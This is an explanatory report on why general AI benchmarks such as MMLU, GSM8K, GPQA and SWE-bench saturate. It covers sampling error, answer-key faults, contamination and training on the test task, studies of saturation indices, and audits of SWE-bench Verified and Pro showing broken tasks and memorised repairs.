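# Why General AI Benchmarks Saturate and Whether Domain-Specific Evaluations Can Replace Them

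## What is a benchmark, and when is it saturated?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers, researchers and buyers use benchmarks to compare AI models, especially large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A general benchmark tests a broad ability such as reasoning, mathematics or coding. A domain-specific evaluation takes its tasks from the work of one profession or industry and judges the results by that field's standards. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near the top and the gaps between them are too small to mean much. Many general benchmarks are saturated, which has turned attention to domain-specific evaluations as a possible replacement.

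Benchmarks are much older than chatbots, and their results have shifted a good deal of funding. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency. State-of-the-art AI could not beat simple statistical methods on it, which helped cause a long shortage of AI funding. In 2012 a neural network won by a wide margin on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images, and interest in AI returned.

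### One task, from prompt to score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks and divides each into a phenomenon (the ability the benchmark is meant to measure), a task and a metric. Its worked example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct number.

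*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021), which introduced GSM8K, includes this sample problem: Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six people. Three of them drink 3 sodas each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. How many sodas are left?

The prompt is the text given to the model. It contains the problem, usually with instructions about the form of the answer and sometimes with a few solved examples. The harness is the software that supplies tools, memory and instructions during the test. In the original GSM8K experiments, it included a calculator that computed the result whenever the model wrote a calculation in a special notation. The model then writes a solution that ends in a number. The grader compares only that number with the answer key, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the average over about 1,000 test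 problems.

Tina has 36 − 9 − 8 − 5 = 14 sodas left, but the printed answer is 11. The worked solution adds a stray 3 to the number of sodas drunk, and the quality checks missed it. A model that reasons correctly therefore scores 0 on this problem. To score 1, it must make the same mistake or have seen the answer before. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of their problems contained serious errors. Errors at that rate hardly matter while models fail half the test, but they matter a lot once models fail only three or four problems in a hundred.

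Grading can also go wrong in mundane ways. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, gives no points for answers in the wrong format on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, so a model with poor formatting can score below random guessing. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. The grader had rejected "96.12" where the key held more decimal places, some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. A score therefore depends on the model, the harness and the grader, and it can be hard to tell from the number alone which of them caused a low result.

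### Sampling error

Even a flawless test holds only some of the questions that its makers could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. The score is then an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool, and the standard error says how far off such an estimate typically is. For tasks with right-or-wrong grading, where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* the number of tasks, the formula is

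$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model solves 80% of 500 tasks, its score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. HumanEval, a well-known coding benchmark, has only 164 tasks, so a score of around 85% has a standard error of about 3 points.

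The formula can make a test look more precise than it is when the questions are not independent, such as ten translations of one mathematics question or ten questions about one passage of text. When Miller corrected for such grouping on a popular reading benchmark, the standard error tripled. Models also choose their words partly at random, so their answers change from run to run. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper that introduces statistical software for evaluations, the scores from two runs of a single model can differ by more than the published scores of two rival models. In a public ranking that the paper re-analyzed, a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

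A partial remedy is to compare two models question by question on the same test. The same questions are usually hard for both, so this gives a smaller error than comparing their average scores. But only 16% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

### Saturation, ceilings and human baselines

Saturation can be defined fairly exactly in terms of sampling error. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the benchmark's ceiling. It also combines the size of the score gaps and the sampling error into a numerical index. If the top models' scores cluster well below the ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation. For example, all of the models might be stuck at 30% because they share a weakness, or because the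 test is noisy or faulty, and a new kind of model could spread the scores out again.

The ceiling is the highest score a benchmark allows in practice. It is often below 100% because some questions have wrong answer keys, and a model can earn those points only by luck. Nobody knows the exact ceiling of most tests, so Akhtar and colleagues use the best score to date as a stand-in.

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, is an example of a saturated benchmark. On September 1, 2026, the *GPQA Diamond* page of Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, listed its top three models at 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. The standard error at that level is about 1.5 points, twice the gap between first and third place. By a rough calculation that treats each score as independent, the 25th-place model is the first whose gap to the leader is statistically significant. Comparing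 the models question by question would probably separate a few more of them, though not the top three. Vals AI has archived the benchmark and no longer runs it on new models.

A human baseline is the score that people of stated expertise get on the same tasks as the models under stated conditions. Models can pass this baseline and still differ clearly from one another, so reaching human level is different from saturation. The baseline also depends heavily on who took the test. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reported that online crowd workers scored 34.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and estimated that experts would score 89.8%. The researchers based the expert estimate on the scores of the top 5% of candidates in real exams, and made educated guesses where they had no data.

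A published baseline may also come from a different set of questions than the benchmark it is listed under. Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, gives 65% for PhD-level experts and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access on its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page. But Diamond was designed to include only questions that the expert checkers answered correctly, so the 65% most likely belongs to the larger set from which those questions were drawn.

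### From MMLU to GPQA

The four most frequently discussed benchmarks appeared between 2020 and 2023. MMLU was released in September 2020 with 14,079 test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, scored 43.9%, where guessing would give 25%, and Hendrycks and colleagues expected the test to be "an enduring and informative goalpost". HumanEval followed in July 2021. For *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote its 164 Python problems by hand and graded solutions by running them against short automatic checks. Their model Codex solved 28.8%, and GPT-3 solved none. GSM8K came that October. Extrapolating from the models of the day, Cobbe and colleagues calculated that scoring 80% would take a model with 10<sup>16</sup> parameters, about 57,000 times the size of GPT-3,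 but far smaller models have long since passed 80%. GPQA arrived in late 2023, with questions designed to be hard to answer even with a web search. Leading models now score above 90% on MMLU, and Akhtar and colleagues cite HumanEval as a case of rapid saturation. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated", and Artificial Analysis lists a top score of 96.3% on its Diamond set, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On GSM8K, failures are rare enough to be discussed individually. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly misses one problem, which is more or less a trick question. Harder benchmarks, including SWE-bench for coding and FrontierMath for mathematics, replaced these four as the main tests of new models.

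### What a high score does and does not establish

Calling a benchmark "solved" can mean three different things. The most modest claim is that the test no longer separates the best models. Scores and standard errors are enough to establish this, but they don't show that the models are equally good, because the test may miss differences between them. Anthropic reports that Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests asked for code in a single attempt and missed the model's gains on longer, more complex tasks. Qodo then built new tests that gave a clearer picture.

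The bolder claim that models have mastered the skill requires construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. GSM8K requires reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as logic, so a wrong answer may have little to do with reasoning. Bean and colleagues judge it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but ask for more clarity when people use the results as evidence of "logical reasoning" in general. They make a similar point about AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score is little evidence of how a model handles awkward ones. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers in the review gave any evidence that their test measured what it was supposed to.

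Contamination also weakens the case for mastery. A test is contaminated when its questions, answers or close variants are in a model's training data, so that the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on vast amounts of text and code from the internet, where popular test questions circulate. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand to avoid this, noting that more than ten public code repositories already held solutions to problems from one programming-contest site. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which scores were significantly lower on newly written problems like those in GSM8K, and they conclude that contamination has probably contributed to the rise in GSM8K scores over the years.

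Employers care most about the claim that models are useful at work. That claim depends on predictive validity, the degree to which a test score forecasts performance outside the test. A score can reflect real mastery of a subject and still lack predictive validity. For example, a model might know everything that a graduate physics exam covers but be of little help in a laboratory, where much of the work is finding out why equipment has stopped working. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues examined used complete real-world tasks. Scores on the others may still predict useful work, but confirming this requires evidence from outside the benchmark. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, cautions that even technically valid scores do not always translate into real-world utility.

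Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral. They point out that if a test is valid and its data are clean, many models scoring near the ceiling may simply be able to do the task. Saturation becomes a problem when people interpret those scores as mastery or usefulness without the evidence either claim needs.

### Tests built from a profession's work

Domain-specific evaluations try to make tests more like the job by basing them on the work itself. For example, AA-AnalystAgent, a test run by Artificial Analysis, gives an AI agent (a model that can use tools over many steps) a collection of spreadsheets and documents and asks the kind of quantitative question a business analyst regularly has to answer. The arithmetic may be no harder than in the problem about Tina's sodas. But a word problem includes only the numbers needed to solve it, while an analyst has to find the right figures and notice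 when two files define "customer" differently.

Some of this work has a single right answer that a program can check. For work that doesn't, such as a memo or a contract, a human expert or another AI model, known as a model judge, grades the result using a rubric, a list of criteria that often carry different weights. Tests of this general kind now exist for fields including tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and law.

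The standard error formula also applies to benchmarks made of realistic tasks. These tasks take more time and money to write and grade, which creates pressure to use fewer of them. With 120 right-or-wrong tasks, a model that passes 80% has a standard error of 3.7 points, about twice that of a 500-task test at the same pass rate.

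## Why do scores reach the ceiling so quickly?

Most AI benchmarks now saturate within months, and very good ones last a year or two, according to a 2026 podcast from Epoch AI. Developers then tend to drop them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came out without scores on MMLU or MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, but adds that developers may also omit a test because of cost or strategy. This turnover makes progress hard to follow. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examines 57 model cards, the documents developers publish alongside new models. Only a third of the results on agent tasks were comparable with those for the same developer's previous flagship. The rest used a different benchmark, version,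 subset or harness.

Better models are part of the explanation, but scores can also climb, or bunch together, for reasons that have little to do with ability.

### Real gains in ability

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) collects the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks from February 2019 to December 2025 and tracks the best score to date on each. These records can only go up, so the fact that they rose together on tests with quite different demands is more informative than the rise itself. If the answers to one test had leaked, only scores on that test should have risen.

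The gains also come in jumps. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, counts roughly three. Around the time of GPT-4, models became able to do most of the simpler question-answering and text-manipulation tasks then in use. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, then immediately saturated some mathematics benchmarks. Most recently, coding agents started to work well. A benchmark released just before such a jump may saturate very soon afterward. Burnham gives GPQA as a counterexample. It predates the current kind of reasoning model, but he considers it saturated only from the winter of 2025, two years after its release. It was expensive to make, with many experts reviewing each question.

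*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how the share of tasks in a fixed test that still separate models shrinks as the models improve. Models solve the easy tasks first, and a task that every leading model solves adds the same amount to each of their scores. If the leaders all solve the same 440 tasks out of 500, only the other 60 can distinguish them, and some of those may have faulty answer keys.

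### Training aimed at the format

A model can get better at a test by practicing the type of task, without seeing the test's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. Developers do it when they add question-and-answer material to the text a model first learns from, or when they choose the mix of training data that gives the best benchmark scores. The researchers don't regard it as cheating, and compare it to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. Runners who had done so were better prepared, and the organizers didn't ban the practice, which other athletes then took up.

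To measure the effect, they tested 56 base models, which have not yet had the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. They compared models from before and after November 2023, around when developers' reports began to mention these practices. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, the newer ones led by an average of 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, or fine-tuning, before each test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards the gap was small and not statistically significant. The older models had improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little, as one would expect if the newer ones had already had the practice.

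Two further experiments support this reading. In the first, the researchers fine-tuned only a copy of each older model, and the copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. In the second, they changed the question format on two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. These are usually scored by checking which answer text the model assigns the highest probability of following the question, and newer models had no advantage under this method. When the researchers listed the same answers as options to choose from, as MMLU does, the newer models led by roughly as much as they did on MMLU. Removing the listed options from MMLU made their lead there disappear. The questions were the same in both formats, so memorized answers are an unlikely explanation. Much of the newer models' lead on MMLU seems to have come from skill at multiple choice.

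Equal preparation also changed the rankings. On GSM8K, models moved by 7.7 places on average, and one moved by 21. Models trained with more computation still scored higher, so the result casts doubt on gains at a given level of computation but not on progress as a whole. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the same numbers may not hold for today's leading models. Equal preparation also requires enough suitable training data and the ability to fine-tune every model in the comparison.

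In a follow-up, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models on the practice material of each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. They measured how closely each pair of benchmarks agreed on the models' ranking, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. Average agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order about 88% of the time, up from 76%. Some of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore comes from models having practiced for different tests. The study included no models with more than 14 billion parameters.

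Developers now build practice material for agents too. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checks 1,535 training tasks for copies and close paraphrases of 3,251 items from existing tests, including Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work in a computer's command line. This check can catch a leaked question, but it can't remove the benefit of practicing similar tasks.

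### Contamination that filters miss

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for passages that share long strings of text with a test question, which misses reworded versions of the question. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such versions in Olmo 3's public training data. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the earlier text. They used one AI model to find similar items and another to judge whether learning to solve each item would be enough to solve the test problem.

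They found at least one such item for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of programming-contest problems from CodeForces. For example, one MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained the same exercise with a different solution. The most effective filter they tried removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together removed less than 1% of the MBPP ones. The MBPP result partly reflects how ordinary the exercises are, since it would be hard to collect a large amount of Python code without including a function that flattens a list.

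The researchers then trained models on reworded copies of half the problems in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the other half, which the models had not seen. When duplicates made up about 4 in every 10,000 training items, a more realistic share, accuracy on unseen problems still rose by 10 to 11 points. The gains mostly did not extend to related benchmarks, so the models had apparently learned to solve MuSR-style problems rather than to reason better in general.

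There are two reasons for caution. The search found no natural duplicates of MuSR, so the realistic dose is an estimate carried over from other tests. The related benchmark used for comparison was also so hard that Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it, which would make any benefit hard to detect. Still, a 10-point gain would be enough to reorder most leaderboards. Contamination is also a concern for SWE-bench, where, as Akhtar and colleagues note, OpenAI found that scores increasingly reflect exposure to the code repositories behind the tasks.

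### Too few tasks, and too little information from each

Leading models can also become impossible to rank while a test still has many unsolved tasks. In September 2024, the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, spanned 19.2 points, and Dong and colleagues could sort them into three statistically distinct groups. By September 2026, the top ten spanned 3.6 points and formed a single group, with scores of only about 76% to 80%. Together they had solved 91% of the tasks, so the test's ceiling does not explain why their scores were so close.

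The test can usually detect a gap of about 6.3 points, but the largest gap between adjacent scores in the top ten was 1.4 points. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, detecting a gap that small would take about 20 times as many tasks, or roughly 10,000.

Grading can also discard information. Most agent benchmarks record only whether a run passed or failed. ALE-Bench uses 40 programming contests in which there is always room for a better solution, and its official contest scores separate the top ten models into three groups. Dong and colleagues re-scored the same runs as pass or fail, with the median human contestant as the bar. Five models then passed 39 of the 40 problems, and the top ten became statistically indistinguishable. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human, but pass/fail grading did not record by how much.

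The usual response is to set a higher standard for success. When the researchers required models to match the contest winner, the newer models separated into two groups, but 89% of the older models scored zero on every task. Without any new tasks, partial credit that continued above the human reference separated the newest top ten into three groups and still gave a sensible ranking of the older models.

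The same thing happens on Terminal-Bench, where one task is to speed up a slow database query. The test measures the running time, compares it with a threshold and discards it. In a small re-run that kept such measurements, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed a task on speeding up portfolio calculations every time. Claude Opus 5's typical solution made the code 10.9 times faster, while the other two models' solutions made it 1.3 times faster. But only 18 of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks measure a quantity of this kind, and a sample of 30 SWE-bench Verified tasks contained none. Finer grading helps less when a task has a single correct end state, and the number of tasks then matters more.

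### Measuring saturation in 60 benchmarks

The study by Akhtar and colleagues is a broad attempt to find out which kinds of benchmark saturate. Its saturation index, which runs from 0 to 1, compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the sampling error. If *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>5</sub> are their scores, then

$$SE_{\Delta} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n_{\text{eff}}} + \frac{s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_{\Delta}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

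Here *SE*<sub>Δ</sub> is the standard error of the gap, *R* is the gap measured in standard errors, and *S* is the index. The index is 1 when models are tied and falls toward 0 as the gap grows. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high.

The ordinary formula would use the full number of tasks, *n*, but the study uses a discounted number, *n*<sub>eff</sub>, equal to the square root of *n*. The benchmarks range from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand, and using the full number would make the largest ones look unsaturated almost automatically.

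The discount can raise the index considerably. Suppose a test has 400 tasks, the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 88%. The discounted size is 20, which gives a standard error of 9.9 points. The 2-point gap is 0.20 standard errors, and the index is about 0.96, or very high saturation. Without the discount, the standard error is 2.2 points, the gap is 0.90 standard errors and the index is about 0.44, which counts as moderate in the study. The discount can even hide a real difference. If the fifth model scored 84%, the index would still be about 0.73, in the high range, although a 6-point gap on 400 tasks is statistically significant by the ordinary formula.

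The researchers drew most of their candidate benchmarks from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. A benchmark from these reports had to appear in at least five of them, use only text and have a reasonably current leaderboard. The team then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. Twenty-three researchers recorded the properties of the final 60 benchmarks, including their age, size and who wrote the questions.

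Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 in the very high range. Several supposed safeguards made no detectable difference. Tests with private questions had index values similar to those of public tests, and open-ended tests resisted saturation no better than multiple-choice tests. English-only tests were saturated more often than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average, which probably explains the difference. Tests written by experts did seem to resist saturation better than others of a similar age. In an analysis of all the properties together, greater age and a smaller number of tasks had the most consistent links with saturation.

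### How far these findings can be trusted

The finding on private tests is weak because the sample contained only four of them. Even if none of the four had been saturated, compared with 29 of the 56 public tests, chance alone would produce a split that extreme about 6% of the time, which misses the usual 5% threshold for significance. The study therefore can't show whether private questions help. The conference slides by Akhtar and colleagues nevertheless list private test sets under "Myth Busting" and state that they have no protective effect.

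Age is also a less certain factor than the study's summary suggests. Of the benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the upward trend in the index was not statistically significant. The figure for the youngest group may matter more, since it means many benchmarks saturate within two years.

Part of the link with test size comes from how the index is calculated. With scores fixed at 90% and 88%, increasing the number of tasks from 400 to 10,000 lowers the index from 0.96 to about 0.82. Larger tests do measure more precisely, so the advice to use more tasks is sound, but the correlation is not independent evidence for it.

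The number of benchmarks counted as saturated also depends on the discount. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the full number of tasks, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. Their ranking by saturation changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The study is therefore better evidence of how saturated benchmarks are relative to each other than of how many are saturated.

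Finally, a high index doesn't show that models have reached a ceiling. The index uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so the top models are always close to it by definition. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, had an index of 0.99 with top scores of around 79%, which the researchers themselves describe as stagnation. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applied the index to different types of task. The highly saturated mathematics tests all had near-perfect top scores, but most writing tests were highly saturated even though their top scores were well below the maximum. Majumdar suggests that writing has a lower ceiling because what counts as good depends partly on the reader. Whatever the reason, the 29 saturated benchmarks include some that models have not mastered.

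The result for expert-written tests is plausible, and GPQA's relatively slow saturation is consistent with it. But experts may write harder questions, and the study doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of authorship.

### The old recipe and four ways out

Many benchmarks also saturate quickly because they resemble one another. In May 2026, Burnham argued in Epoch AI's newsletter that reasoning benchmarks had long followed one recipe, which was now obsolete. The tasks use only text, the answers are easy to grade, and human experts need at most several hours but still do better than AI. Such tests are relatively cheap to build and run, but the same features make them easier for models. In Burnham's view, models are worse at visual and spatial reasoning than at reasoning about text. And when a task defines success precisely, a model can check its own attempts and keep improving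 them.

Burnham proposes giving up at least one part of the recipe. The easiest change is to add images. Epoch staff laid out and labeled the parts of an IKEA furniture kit, gave models the manual and asked in which step each part was first used. The best models scored around 40%. Informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour, though there was no proper human baseline. One person can build a test like this in about a week, so this option may require the least work. Such tests may not stay difficult for long, since Burnham expects visual reasoning to improve rapidly.

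Another option is to make the tasks much longer. Burnham suggests very large software projects, as well as long runs of a strategic card game such as Magic: The Gathering to test whether a model gets better with experience. Length alone may not be enough. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch AI, designed MirrorCode to stay difficult by asking models to rebuild existing programs without seeing their source code. The best models rebuilt one whose original had about 16,000 lines, a job that Adamczewski guesses would take an unassisted engineer several weeks. The tasks are long but very precisely specified, and many of the early ones were saturated before the benchmark came out.

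Benchmark makers can also accept work that is hard to grade. Burnham recommends using systems in which people already judge one another's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. A model could similarly compete for a best-paper award, submit an article to a law review or enter a short-story contest. The study of 60 benchmarks found that open-ended answers gave no protection against saturation, but it counted any answer the model writes itself as open-ended. That includes answers to GSM8K, which a program can grade by checking one number. Burnham's proposal instead concerns work that needs expert judgment, which is slower and more expensive to grade.

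The remaining option is to set tasks beyond the ability of human experts. Epoch's FrontierMath: Open Problems uses mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a program can check. Optimization tasks such as those in ALE-Bench are another example, because a faster program or a better schedule is usually possible. The results from Dong and colleagues suggest that these tasks will also saturate unless the scoring rewards performance above the human reference.

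In May 2026, Burnham thought all four options were still far from saturated, but they take more time and money than the old approach. Epoch AI's podcast mentions benchmarks that cost millions of dollars to build. Adamczewski thinks such costs can be justified because knowing what AI can do matters more as it becomes more powerful. To reduce the risk of wasted work, Burnham suggests releasing a few of the harder tasks early to see whether models can already do them.

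### When saturation is good news

Burnham considers a benchmark useful even if models saturate it on the day of its release, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite result. The MirrorCode results, for example, showed that models could do software work that the benchmark's designer had expected to be very hard, although they disappointed anyone who wanted a test that would last. A saturated test can also remain useful, for instance as a check that a new model has not lost an old skill.

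This optimism has limits. Adamczewski says that people would be much worse off if every benchmark were saturated, because nothing would show which model was better. In their slides, Akhtar and colleagues say the worst case is saturation on a benchmark with known validity problems, because it creates false confidence that a question about AI's abilities has been settled. Of the 60 benchmarks they studied, 40 had documented quality problems, such as contamination, ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys.

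## What did audits of the coding and mathematics tests find?

Auditors checked two of the best-known general benchmarks task by task and found faults in a large share of the tasks in both SWE-bench, which consists of real software repairs, and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Some faults in the coding tests lowered scores and others raised them, so it is hard to say what a given score meant. In mathematics, the faults mostly led scores to understate how good the models already were.

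### How a SWE-bench task works

SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses problem reports, called issues, from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A programmer had already fixed each issue through a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write its own change.

Grading depends on two groups of automatic checks. The first group fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The second passes both before and after a correct fix, so a failure there means the model's change broke something else. The model is not shown the checks and gets credit only if all of them pass.

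The checks come from the original pull request, where they confirmed one particular repair, so a different repair that works just as well sometimes fails them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an early attempt to deal with this. In 2024 the company had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. This set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard benchmark in announcements of new models.

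### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that o3, one of its older reasoning models, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team re-checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

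In 49 of those tasks the checks were too strict. In one, the issue is a request for Pylint, a tool that inspects Python code, to show type hints in its diagrams. Type hints label the kind of data a variable holds. The programmer who added this feature wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the checks load that function by name. The name doesn't appear in the issue, so a model that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before the checks test what its code does.

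In another 26 tasks, the checks were too broad. For example, a pull request for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, fixed three faults in one function. The SWE-bench task describes only one of them, but the checks cover all three. Models often fixed the described fault but failed the checks for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had various other problems.

If no model could pass a faulty task, the ceiling of the benchmark would be

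$$\frac{500 - 82}{500} = 83.6\%$$

The best score was less than 3 points below that, a difference of about 14 tasks. So models appeared to have almost nothing left to gain, although the leaderboard seemed to leave room for another 19 points.

But models can score above 84%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The ten leading entries that Dong and colleagues examined in September 2026 had together solved 91% of the benchmark, or about 455 tasks. Only 418 tasks are free of the faults identified in the audit, so those entries must have passed at least 37 or so of the faulty ones. A model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement from the conventions of the surrounding code, or it may have already seen the answer.

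### Models that could recite the repairs

OpenAI found its first clue in GPT-5.2's written reasoning. In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the checks require a setting called `edit_only` that the issue does not clearly ask for. The model recalled that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1, which is information found in Django's release notes.

OpenAI then looked for contamination more systematically. It gave GPT-5 the full details of each task, including the reference repair, and had it prompt three other models over 15 turns to see what they could reproduce. A model judge rated how much task-specific detail their replies contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. All three models could reproduce the reference repair or exact details of the issue for some tasks.

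The published examples vary in strength as evidence of memorization. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash returned the problem, the corrected rule for valid usernames and the line numbers where the rule belonged, which is hard to explain except by memorization. GPT-5.2 reproduced a repair exactly, but its prompt had included most of the sentence that described the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, but the comment was already in the code before the repair, where any model taking the test could read it. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model could recite, so the examples cannot show how much the exposure raised scores. Still, the 31 near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the gain in the best score over the previous six months.

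Another way to look for contamination is to write new tasks of the same kind. OpenAI did this for ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on the original test and 39.0% on a version made from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%. The new vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit, so these large drops are an upper limit on how much familiarity with the original tasks raised the scores.

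### SWE-bench Pro and its retraction

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Contamination seemed rarer there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But its tasks were also extracted automatically from the history of existing projects, so the same mismatch between issues and checks could recur.

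OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of those tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running the checks and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and judged 249 broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. The coding results it published for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 include neither SWE-bench Pro nor the earlier SWE-bench Verified.

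The second audit also found that some checks covered too little of the requested feature, so incomplete repairs passed. The engineers saw this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. The first audit, of SWE-bench Verified, was unlikely to find this fault because it started from tasks that o3 often failed, and a check that lets bad code through rarely causes a failure. SWE-bench Verified therefore probably contains such checks too, among the 362 tasks that nobody audited. Even sound checks don't show whether a project's maintainers would accept the code.

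### Why some flaws lower scores and others raise them

Checks that are too strict and issues that omit or misstate a requirement cause correct work to fail, while checks that are too loose let incorrect work pass. If every broken task in SWE-bench Pro failed correct work, the highest possible score would be 66% by the engineers' count of broken tasks or 73% by the agents' count. The best model scored 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 105 broken tasks by the engineers' count or 56 by the agents'. Loose checks can explain only 69 of the 105, or 30 of the 56. The model must therefore have passed a few dozen tasks whose faults should have made them harder, either by guessing well or by remembering the solutions.

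These errors do not reliably cancel out. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, 70 are sound, 20 have checks so strict that even good work fails unless the model already knows their hidden requirements, and 10 have checks so loose that any reasonable attempt passes. A model that can do 80% of the work scores 56 + 0 + 10 = 66, and one that can do 60% scores 42 + 0 + 10 = 52, so a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 14. If the weaker model learned the hidden requirements of 15 of the strict tasks from its training data, it scores 67 and ranks first.

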